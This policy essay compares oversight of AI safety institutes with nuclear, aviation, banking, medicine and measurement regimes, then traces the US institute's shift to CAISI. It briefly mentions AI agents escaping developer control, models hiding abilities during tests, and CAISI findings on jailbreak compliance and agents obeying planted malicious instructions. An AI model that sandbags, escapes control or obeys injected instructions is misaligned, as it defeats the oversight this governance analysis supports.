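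The missing kilogram is one-eighth of a significant quantity. Losses are harder to detect at large plants. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without any theft. So inspectors also need the seals, the cameras and frequent visits.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Inspectors can verify everything a country declares and still miss what it hides. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found a large secret uranium enrichment programme, part of it at a site they had been visiting. Their main job had been to verify Iraq's declarations, and they had little means of searching for anything else. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that the IAEA's detection of secret work in Iraq, and later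 in Iran, depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

The IAEA responded with the model Additional Protocol, which its Board approved in 1997. A state that adopts it has to declare more, including its uranium mines, certain research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material that a clean-up missed. However, the protocol is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline it. States can also leave the NPT, as North Korea did in 2003.

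AI institutes are roughly where the IAEA was before 1991, in that they test only the models developers show them. If a company used a more capable model internally for a year, an institute might never learn of it unless someone reported it. Better tests would not reveal such a model, so any effective system of AI inspection would need a way to look for undeclared models and protection for employees who report them.

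### Preventing accidents

The main international rules on nuclear accidents came after 26 April 1986, when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout and raised the alarm. On 26 September the IAEA's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country responsible for an accident that may send dangerous radiation across a border to promptly tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where, directly or through the IAEA. Governments agreed on this in five months, partly because experts had drafted voluntary guidelines before the accident.

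This would be the easiest of the nuclear arrangements for the AI institutes to copy, because it needs no inspectors. But while other countries can detect a radioactive cloud with their own instruments, they may not be able to detect a stolen model or an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control. The promise would therefore be worth little unless companies had to report such incidents to their governments.

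The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 covers the routine running of civil nuclear power stations. Members must have a safety law and a regulator that is separate from the bodies promoting nuclear power. Every three years each member reports on how it is meeting its duties, and the others send written questions and discuss the answers at a review meeting. The convention provides for no inspectors or penalties, so it relies largely on embarrassment to make members comply. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment with stricter design requirements for plants. In 2015 the members chose a non-binding declaration instead.

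The power companies also review one another. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which sends teams of engineers from other companies to a plant to watch the staff at work and advise the managers. The reports are confidential, which encourages frankness but leaves the public unable to judge a plant. Companies have good reason to take part, because a serious accident at one plant can turn people around the world against nuclear power.

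AI developers have a similar interest in avoiding one another's disasters, and the leading ones already belong to the Frontier Model Forum. But a power company in France does not compete for customers with one in Japan, while AI developers compete with each other almost everywhere. AI developers would probably be much less willing than power companies to let a rival's engineers watch them work.

The institutes could more easily adopt the review meetings. The Network's members already compare test results. They could also report regularly on how they choose models, protect secrets and respond when a developer refuses access. Members could question one another about these reports. This would not require a treaty or access to a company's models, but it would give the members no new power over developers.

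### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the nuclear case because people saw early on that the technology was powerful and dangerous, and because countries were competing to develop it. They also list many ways AI differs from nuclear technology. The table adds lessons from the later nuclear institutions.

| Feature | Nuclear energy | AI | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
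| What inspectors can count | Uranium and plutonium | Chips, but not copies of software | Only partly |
| Who develops it | Governments, in the early decades | Mostly private firms | Only with national laws that bind firms |
| Measurement | Agreed units and danger levels | Immature tests and no agreed danger level | Not yet |
| Undeclared activity | Iraq's secret programme | Models that a developer does not show | Yes, as a warning |
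| Accident warnings | A duty to notify countries at risk | Mostly voluntary disclosure | Yes, if companies have to report |
| Peer review | Review meetings and WANO | Joint tests by institutes | Yes, more easily for institutes than for firms |

In the terms of the 1946 report, AI software is more like clay than uranium. A theft of 8 kg of plutonium leaves the accounts 8 kg short, but nothing is missing after a thief copies a model. Supporters of inspection often suggest counting the specialised chips that developers use to train models, since these are physical objects. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, think that controlling such inputs may make monitoring more feasible.

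Unlike the significant quantity of plutonium, the amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model may shrink over time, which would make counting chips less effective. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 million after two years and $1 million after four. Inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would catch the first developers to reach a dangerous level but miss many of those who followed.

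Measuring AI models is just as difficult. Two competent laboratories that weigh the same sample of plutonium should get nearly the same answer, and the IAEA can compare the result with its 8 kg threshold. The AI institutes are still working out how to get matching scores for the same model, and they have no equivalent threshold.

Private ownership of AI developers complicates a treaty, because a government first has to bind its own companies. But once inspectors have legal powers, an AI developer might be much easier to inspect than Iraq was. Unlike a state, a company cannot withdraw from a treaty such as the NPT or veto a sanction, and its home government can take it to court.

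### An "IAEA for AI"

The most prominent advocates of the idea are AI developers. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that "superintelligence" would probably need "something like an IAEA", according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. For systems above a certain level of capability or computing power, this body could carry out inspections, demand audits, test for safety and restrict how developers used them. The IAEA has less power than this, since it cannot forbid a country to switch on a power reactor. The proposal is closer to Baruch's authority, which would have had the power to license.

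Altman repeated the suggestion at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 and said such a body must be able to respond quickly, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The nuclear precedent for speed is discouraging. Eleven years passed between Baruch's speech and the founding of the IAEA, and six between the discoveries in Iraq and the Additional Protocol.

Later in 2026 he told staff that an IAEA-like body was one of three ways control of advanced AI might develop, according to Inc. Russia, citing The Information. The agency would carry out audits and track the use of computing power and energy. It would need cooperation from the countries that build leading models, including China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia oppose such regulation because they think it would mainly protect the leading companies. They have commercial interests too, but an agency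 that wrote its rules with OpenAI's help would have to take their objection seriously.

Some researchers also favour the model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the NPT and the IAEA among the strongest precedents for AI, because they combine legal duties with technical inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes starting with limited safeguards and extending them over time, as the IAEA did. It responds to the criticism that the IAEA has failed by noting that most assessments find the agency remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring compliance.

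That reply is mostly convincing. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI* cites North Korea's 1994 departure from the agency as a major blow. But inspectors had noticed by 1992 that North Korea's declarations about plutonium were inconsistent. The inspectors did their job, but the governments they warned could not agree on how to stop the programme. An AI inspectorate might face the same problem if its findings went to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes.

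Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are more cautious. They propose an organisation that would set standards and help countries apply them, but leave open whether it would monitor compliance. They expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult", though they think rival powers may still share an interest in safety.

Other researchers doubt that the IAEA model fits AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that an "IAEA for AI" could copy the agency's form without the knowledge that makes its inspections work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that diplomacy is slow compared with AI development and that industry risks capturing the regulator. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an alternative in which several overlapping institutions share the work. Where inspectors cannot verify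 compliance with a rule, governments might still borrow other practices from arms control, such as disclosing more about their activities and keeping their experts in contact.

The critics are right about the institutes as they are now, both because software is hard to count and because inspectors need a promise to check. IAEA inspectors can look for diverted plutonium because states have promised not to divert it and experts have agreed how to measure it. The Network's members have made no comparable promise about AI models, and their shared tests are still too crude to help enforce one. If governments wanted to begin, they could start modestly, as the IAEA did with its early rules for a few small reactors. They could agree to declare only the very largest training runs and let inspectors check the chips and electricity those runs use.

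## What do aviation, banking, medicines and measurement bodies teach?

IAEA inspectors look for states that cheat. In most other fields, governments coordinate because aircraft, money and medicines cross borders and nobody wants to check everything twice. National agencies do the checking, and an international body gives them common rules or a way to compare their work. The AI institutes already work somewhat like this, so these fields are probably a better guide than nuclear inspection to what the institutes could achieve soon.

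Much of this coordination depends on mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's tests or certificates instead of repeating the work. An agency that accepts a foreign certificate no longer examines the product itself, so it has to examine the foreign agency to know whether to trust the certificate.

### Aviation: rules from Montreal, penalties from Washington

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal, sets standards for licensing crews, operating aircraft and keeping them fit to fly. Its authority comes from the Chicago Convention of 1944. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), calls the standards "presumptively binding" on member states, but a country can tell ICAO that its own rules differ. ICAO cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft.

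ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, can audit governments. In 2005 it extended its audits to all the safety-related parts of its rules and began doing about 40 a year. Every member had to host at least one by the end of 2010. ICAO has since moved to continuous monitoring, and says its audit programme had reached 187 member states, or 97% of them, by January 2025. The auditors still depend on host states' cooperation, and ICAO's *USOAP REPORT 2022 2024* lists ten activities that states asked it to postpone.

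The United States added a penalty. After a foreign airline had a major accident in New York in 1990, the FAA began to assess whether other countries' regulators, not their individual airlines, met ICAO's standards. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists eight things its assessors examine, including a country's aviation laws, the training of its inspectors and how it deals with the safety problems it finds. The FAA then publishes a rating of Category 1 if the country meets the standards or Category 2 if it does not.

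Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and U.S. airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under a U.S. flight number. Restrictions can begin before a downgrade. Under a policy in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA freezes a country's services at their current level once it tells the country that it has serious concerns and will reassess it. The FAA also stops accepting certificates from the country's regulator under any mutual recognition agreement. In April 2025 the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) put Bangladesh in Category 2, along with six Eastern Caribbean states that share one regulator.

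The FAA thinks the programme works. Its first assessments found shortcomings in two-thirds of the regulators, whereas by 2022, 90% of the countries with a rating were in Category 1. The real improvement may be smaller, because the FAA rates only countries whose airlines want to fly to the United States or share flights with American airlines, and it removes countries that have been inactive for two years. Some weak regulators may therefore have left the list without improving. Still, governments have a strong reason to hire inspectors when their airlines want to fly to the United States.

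Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could likewise restrict imports of AI from places without certified oversight, and compare this to bans on flights from jurisdictions without "ICAO-certification". ICAO sets the standard and audits against it, but in the American programme the FAA decides which airlines may expand their flights. An AI version would presumably also depend on a large market being willing to turn products away. The United States could do this in aviation because foreign airlines wanted to fly there. But it exports most frontier models, so the leverage would lie with importers, above all the EU.

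### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators also rely on one another to approve aircraft. The regulator in the manufacturer's country certifies a new design, and the others validate that certificate by checking selected parts. An agreement between the EU and the United States has governed this since 2011. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that Patrick Ky, who ran the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), later told members of the European Parliament that the agreement had led his agency to get less and less involved in projects the FAA had approved.

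Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in 2012. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that the European team concentrated on the novelties others had pointed out, such as new engines, electronically controlled wing spoilers and new cockpit displays. The aircraft also had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing had rated an unintended activation as a "major" failure rather than a hazardous or catastrophic one, which allowed a less rigorous analysis. MCAS "was not adequately highlighted" to EASA as either new or critical. The US Federal Aviation Administration and EASA both approved the aircraft in March 2017.

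On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX belonging to Lion Air crashed off Indonesia and killed all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual to tell pilots how to handle the fault. EASA adopted the FAA's order the same day, and the aircraft kept flying. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. This time, other countries did not wait for Washington:

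- **11 March:** China ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX, and Indonesia followed about nine hours later. The FAA told foreign regulators that it was reviewing changes to MCAS, and let the aircraft fly.
- **12 March:** Singapore, Australia, Britain, India, the EU and others suspended flights. Axios' *Everything you need to know about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes* (2019) describes Canada and the United States as the key holdouts that day.
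- **13 March:** Canada closed its airspace to the MAX. Its transport minister said that the two doomed flights had moved up and down in a similar way, according to DW's *Boeing grounds entire 737 MAX fleet* (2019). The United States grounded the aircraft later the same day.
- **14 March onwards:** Japan, Russia, Mexico and others followed. By 18 March no airline was flying the MAX.

This broke with custom. Hart (2019), in *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*, recalled that when regulators grounded the DC-10 in 1979 and the Boeing 787 in 2013, the manufacturing country mainly decided when to stop and resume flights. Those aircraft had mechanical faults, whereas the MAX had software that usually worked, and when it failed, some pilots coped and others did not. So every country that trains pilots had its own reason to take part in the decision. The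 argument applies at least as well to AI models, whose behaviour depends on who is using them and in which language.

The FAA let nine foreign regulators, including those of China and Indonesia, examine how it had certified the Boeing 737 MAX's flight controls, as part of the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR). Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, called it the first time an aviation safety regulator had voluntarily asked for such a review and made it public. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had followed its rule for modified aircraft, which allows it not to reassess the parts a change does not affect. The rule worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with their combined effect on an aircraft whose basic design dated from the 1960s. The reviewers warned that complying with every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety". AI developers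 also release successive versions of a model, and an institute that tested only the latest changes could likewise miss their combined effect.

Others blamed the FAA more directly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes the majority staff's finding of "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* calls the international review a blow to the FAA's "long-established primacy".

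EASA examined the aircraft itself for more than 20 months before clearing it in January 2021, after the American, Canadian and Brazilian regulators had done so. It reports finding a danger that the original certification had missed, in which damage to one bundle of wires could move the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch. Ky said his agency had not relied on others for its tests. This was true except for one type of failure, for which EASA relied partly on other regulators' tests because the pandemic limited access to Boeing's simulator. It planned to finish its own tests later.

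An AI institute that relies on a partner's work still needs enough information and staff to judge that work. If Japan's institute accepted CAISI's results, it would need to know what was new in the model and which dangers CAISI had not tested. It would also need enough staff to investigate for itself if something seemed wrong. EASA had enough staff to take the work back, but most AI institutes could not do so.

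### Banking: rules without legal force

In June 1974, West German authorities closed Herstatt Bank during the day's currency trading. Foreign banks had already paid it in German marks and never got their dollars. By the end of the year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, had set up what is now the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. It meets at the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland, and its members are central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Under its charter, its decisions have no legal force.

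In 1988 the committee agreed on its first major rule, Basel I. It required a bank to have capital, roughly its owners' money, equal to at least 8% of its loans and other assets, weighted for risk. Ordinary company loans counted in full, home mortgages for half, and the debt of most rich governments for nothing. A bank with $100 million of company loans and $50 million of home mortgages therefore had weighted assets of $125 million (100 + 50 × 0.5) and needed at least $10 million of capital.

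Basel I began in January 1987, when American and British regulators published a joint proposal for their own banks. Other countries, notably Japan, negotiated rather than risk having to meet a standard they had not helped to write. Within about a decade almost every country with internationally active banks had adopted Basel I, including many that had no seat on the committee. Investors and foreign supervisors treated compliance as a sign that a bank was sound. Under an American law of 1991, a foreign bank that wants to open a branch generally has to show that its home authorities supervise the whole group properly. Ho and colleagues note the same pattern with the Financial Action Task Force, whose rules many non-member countries adopt because they see them as in their own interests.

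Since 2012, teams from other member countries have compared each member's regulations with the Basel text and published a grade. In December 2014 the EU received "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades, while the United States received "largely compliant". The EU kept its seat and paid no fine. A large member can evidently tolerate a bad grade, but one may hurt a small country whose banks depend on foreign lenders.

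The United States helped found the system but has been one of the slowest members to apply its rules. The committee agreed Basel II in 2004. American regulators finished their version only at the end of 2007 and made it compulsory only for the largest banks, none of which left the trial stage before 2014. After the financial crisis they made some of the Basel III rules stricter than the committee required, particularly for the largest banks. But they did not propose their version of the last part, agreed in 2017, until July 2023. Banks campaigned hard against the proposal, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve official in charge of supervision outlined a much milder one. Britain then postponed its own rules to January 2027, partly because of the uncertainty in Washington, and the EU repeatedly delayed the part on trading. Neither wanted its banks to face tougher rules than their American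 competitors faced.

It is encouraging for the AI institutes that a group with no legal power changed the law in most of the world. But its members already had authority over banks in their own countries, and they used it to turn an agreed text into binding rules. CAISI and UK AISI would have to persuade someone else to do that.

Basel also shows that companies adapt to a formula once they know it. Under the 1988 rules, a bank needed no capital to back a promise to lend that lasted a year or less, so banks offered credit lines of 364 days. A bank could also meet the capital requirement and still fail. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, met its requirement shortly before its depositors queued to withdraw their money in September 2007. It had run out of ready cash, which the 8% rule did not measure. A fixed threshold for an AI model's score would risk both problems.

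### Medicines: one file, separate decisions

Until the 1990s, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States, Europe and Japan often had to repeat experiments because the three regulators required different evidence. In April 1990, regulators and drug industry associations from all three regions met in Brussels and founded the International Conference on Harmonisation, which later became the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH).

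Experts from the regulators and companies draft each guideline together. The regulators consult the public, approve the final text without the companies, and put it into effect at home. Regulators disagreed, for example, about how long to test a drug on dogs or other non-rodents before people take it for long periods. European rules accepted six months, and American regulators often wanted twelve. In 1998 ICH settled on nine, although Europe went on accepting six. Two years later ICH agreed on a common structure for the file that a company submits, which let the company assemble most of its evidence once.

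Regulators work from a shared file but make their own decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can reject a drug that European regulators approve on the same evidence. It publishes ICH guidelines as guidance, which a company can ignore if it can satisfy the FDA in some other way. ICH surveys how far its members have put the guidelines into practice, but it has no inspectors and issues no fines. Its main sanction is refusing membership, since a regulator must adopt basic guidelines on drug stability, ingredient manufacturing and clinical trial conduct before it can join.

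ICH became an association under Swiss law in 2015 and opened its membership more widely. Brazil and South Korea joined in 2016 and China in 2017. Ho and colleagues warn that a club of like-minded countries can decide faster but may find it harder to enlist others later. ICH did enlist others, but only after a quarter of a century, and the new members had to accept a large body of guidelines written mostly without them. They had reason to accept because the three founders were the largest markets for new drugs.

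The Network could copy the common file without any government giving up its power to decide. A developer would submit one set of evidence on a new model, covering its tests, its safeguards and the version tested, and each government would draw its own conclusions. Companies might also be more willing to cooperate, since they would not have to answer ten different questionnaires. The danger, as with other AI standards, is that developers would shape the template to suit themselves.

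Recognising another country's inspections took far longer than agreeing on paperwork. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to accept each other's inspections of medicine factories after a three-year transition, but the transition ended without recognition. They revised the agreement in 2017, and the FDA assessed the EU's national inspectorates one by one. It accepted the last of them for human medicines in July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement was signed.

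### Measurement: publishing the differences

The directors of the national measurement institutes of 38 countries signed a mutual recognition arrangement in Paris on 14 October 1999. It is not a treaty. NIST signed for the United States, and China's institute signed too. The arrangement lets a manufacturer in one country use another country's calibration certificate for a thermometer or a set of weights without paying for a second calibration.

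The institutes earn this recognition by measuring the same thing and comparing their results. One laboratory organises the comparison and sends an object to the others in turn, or gives them matching samples. Each laboratory submits its measurement with an uncertainty, normally before seeing anyone else's. The organiser works out a reference value from the results and publishes each laboratory's difference from it.

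For example, a laboratory might measure a metal weight of about one kilogram and get a result 10 micrograms above a reference value it did not help to set. The laboratory's uncertainty is 24 micrograms and the reference value's is 7, both at 95% confidence. The combined uncertainty is 25 micrograms (√(24² + 7²)), so a difference of 10 is unremarkable. If another laboratory claims the same uncertainty but gets a result 60 micrograms above the reference value, it has either made a mistake or overstated its precision.

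Each institute must also run a quality system and let foreign experts review its claims. A public database then lists what it can measure and how precisely. An institute that does badly has to correct the fault, claim less precision or have its entry suspended. Recognition covers one kind of measurement at a time, so an institute trusted to measure mass must qualify separately to measure voltage.

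The AI institutes have already done something similar by accident. In the Network's pilot, the American and Singaporean teams' scores on the same maths problems were 6.5 points apart. If both teams used the full public set of 1,319 problems, chance variation from the questions would explain a difference of only about 1.9 points, so something else was wrong. After the teams corrected the setup, their scores were 0.2 points apart, within the allowance for chance of about 1.4 points. A measurement institute would call the corrected results equivalent.

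So some AI tests are repeatable enough, because they have fixed questions, clear answers and an agreed way of running them. Downloadable models even have an advantage over metal weights, because every copy is identical and can't be scratched in transit. A model that testers can reach only through a company's servers is less suitable, because the company can change it between one institute's test and the next.

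Tests of agents are not yet ready. The Network's third exercise showed how much their scores depend on the run and the marker, though repeated runs and better marking should help. Tests of the most a model can do have a deeper problem. If nine institutes fail to get a model to break into a network and the tenth succeeds legitimately, the tenth is right, and an average would hide the danger. Laboratories that weigh a kilogram, by contrast, are all trying to hit one value, so an unusually high result is suspicious. Before anyone accepted a reassuring result from abroad on what a model can do, the institutes could compare their skill at drawing out an ability and publish which of them missed it.

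A reasonable first use of mutual recognition would cover one type of test, on one version of a model, by institutes that had recently shown they could match one another's results.

### What the successes have in common

| Field | Who sets the rule | Who checks | If a country departs from it | What the United States did | Lesson for AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ICAO's members | ICAO audits states; national regulators certify aircraft and assess one another | It declares a difference; the FAA may freeze its airlines' growth | Penalised weak regulators; certified the 737 MAX, then grounded it after most others | Rely on a partner, but keep the ability to check |
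| Banking | Basel Committee | National supervisors; teams from other members | A poor published grade; possible distrust from investors and host countries | Helped to start Basel I; delayed and changed later rules | Voluntary rules can spread, but large members can stall them |
| Medicines | ICH | Each national regulator | No fine; a regulator without the basic guidelines cannot become a member | Co-founded ICH; kept its own decisions | Share the evidence and leave the decision to each government |
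| Measurement | National institutes, through the 1999 arrangement | Comparisons and foreign experts | Its institute corrects the fault, claims less or loses recognition | Signed through NIST | Recognise one proven kind of test at a time |

All four began by coordinating national bodies that were already competent, rather than with a world regulator. In aviation, banking and medicines, those bodies could refuse a licence at home. Measurement institutes needed less power because their customers wanted the certificates. In every case, staying out also meant losing something: flights to the United States, access to foreign banking markets, drug sales or the acceptance of a calibration. Members could also find out who was falling short, though ICH's methods for doing so were weaker than the others'.

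The AI institutes have some of the necessary competence and have begun to publish their differences. Apart from the EU AI Office, they mostly lack power over companies. Countries lose little by staying out of the Network, as India and Germany have done. If a market required a recognised test before a frontier model went on sale, that would do more to change this than any reform of the Network's structure.

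These four cases are not a fair sample, however. They are famous because they lasted, and they may have been easier from the start. A plane crash is public within hours, and a kilogram does not change when it is tested, as an AI model's behaviour might. Airlines, banks and drug companies also had commercial reasons to want common rules. Even so, the governments that founded ICH took two decades to trust one another's factory inspections. The measurement institutes had even more time, because their countries had been comparing standards under the Metre Convention since 1875, whereas the oldest AI safety institute dates from 2023.

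## How has the US institute's role changed since 2023?

A country that accepts another's test results needs some confidence that the tester will be doing the same job in a few years. The American institute has a mixed record on this. It has had three names in three years, two of them given by the Trump administration, which also rewrote its purpose, removed a director after four days and stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. But its technical staff have kept testing, with more developers and more help from other agencies than before.

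### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute days after the president signed an executive order on AI in autumn 2023. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki.

In August 2024 the institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. It planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements, which the companies did not have to accept. By the end of the year the two institutes had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published a report on each.

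National security was already part of the institute's work. On 20 November 2024, the day the Network first met, the institute launched a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The institute chaired the group, and each agency contributed experts and equipment. For example, a chemist from a weapons laboratory can judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, which few people at a standards agency could do.

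President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, in January 2025, and Kelly left in February. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, quotes his reason: "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said innovators would no longer be limited by these standards.

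This complaint is odd, because the institute had no power over developers. It better fits Biden's order, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Lutnick may have worried that voluntary guidance would become binding in practice. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, warns that voluntary commitments on AI can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them.

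### The two missions, line by line

The middle column of the table draws on the institute's May 2024 strategic vision and the TRAINS announcement. The last column draws on the Commerce Department's June 2025 statement and NIST's March 2026 presentation.

| Subject | US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Advance the science of AI safety, spread safe practices and support other bodies working on safety | Improve the security of AI systems; test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
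| National security | One concern alongside public safety; joint tests with security agencies | The main reason for testing; also look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models |
| Competitiveness | Safety builds the trust that leads people to adopt AI; maintain American leadership | Serve as industry's main contact in government; support the adoption of American AI at home and abroad; track competition with China |
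| Foreign rules | Build a scientific network with other institutes and work towards common methods | Represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation; secure American dominance in AI standards |

Both versions of the institute tested whether AI models could help with hacking and weapons, so this work changed less than the change in wording suggests. But the phrase "demonstrable risks" favours dangers that testers can show in today's models. It gives staff less reason to spend time on dangers that nobody has yet shown clearly, such as a model that hides its abilities during tests.

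The US institute now treats competitiveness as a goal in itself. The old institute also wanted the United States to lead, but argued that safe products would make that happen.

The last line matters most to other governments. The EU AI Office belongs to the Network and also enforces the best-known foreign law that applies to American AI companies. CAISI's staff therefore have instructions to work with the office on measurement and to represent American interests against the kind of rules it enforces. An official can do both honestly, but a European colleague might still wonder whether an American objection to a strict test was based on the science.

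The institute's latest name change did not alter its mandate. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the mission sentence from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". As Arnold & Porter point out, the order gives the new term the old legal definition for now. It also gave Trump's science adviser until late November to propose a new definition to the president, but only Congress could enact it.

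### More developers, more agencies

After its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI could test unreleased models from a total of five developers. NIST counted more than 40 evaluations by then, but this count does not measure how thorough each one was.

Other agencies now do more of the testing too. TRAINS had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the new agreements allow testing in classified environments, whereas CAISI's June 2025 mission was to lead unclassified evaluations. Classified testing lets evaluators compare a model's answers with classified information about a weapon, but most of the Network's members could never see the results.

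CAISI has also examined Chinese models, which its mission singles out. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with several American ones. Under a common jailbreaking technique, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The DeepSeek models also repeated false or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did.

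Weak safeguards endanger anyone who uses a model, no matter who reports them. The propaganda result is less informative, because a test for one government's narratives will tend to find them in that country's models. Lutnick used the report to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. If Kenya's government were choosing between American and Chinese products, it would have good reason to ask a third country to repeat the tests.

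Some of CAISI's work supports other parts of the US government. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) describes an agreement for CAISI to help evaluate tools on USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out AI. Edwards mentions a project with the nonprofit OpenMined on evaluating AI systems without exposing confidential data. If such methods work well enough, a developer might one day let a foreign institute test its systems without giving the institute access to confidential data.

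### What has held it back

In July 2026, Transformer described CAISI as sidelined. Most of its evidence still held in November, when the Associated Press reported on the renamed centre.

In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the institute's director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*, but *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports an official as saying that everyone had understood the appointment to be interim from the start. That makes the resignation less alarming, but it also means the institute has had no permanent director since Burns.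 NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, including its loan. The annual allocation had not risen by November, according to the Associated Press. In July, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI could use more money because it is hard to recruit people who could easily earn more at the companies they would be testing, according to FedScoop.

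In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new testing agreements, without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. In August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is slightly too broad, since NIST has since announced CAISI guidance on preparing for incidents during model training and evaluation. The staff can evidently still publish general advice, but not their findings about particular models.

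CAISI tested an Anthropic model days before the administration imposed export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. Transformer found that the evaluations had little effect on the decision. The president's chief of staff, the treasury secretary, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders competed to influence it. CAISI also played only a minor role in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

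This last limit is the hardest to check because it concerns private conversations and could change quickly. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that Trump signed an order in June asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Officials were drafting voluntary standards for models at the time, and CAISI was reportedly going to play a "crucial" part.

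By autumn the White House was relying more on the companies themselves. On 29 September six of them signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The administration has not explained how it will monitor these promises. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing has if companies hire their own evaluators. CAISSI could check the auditors' work, but the administration does not appear to have given it that job.

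### The Super Intelligence Force

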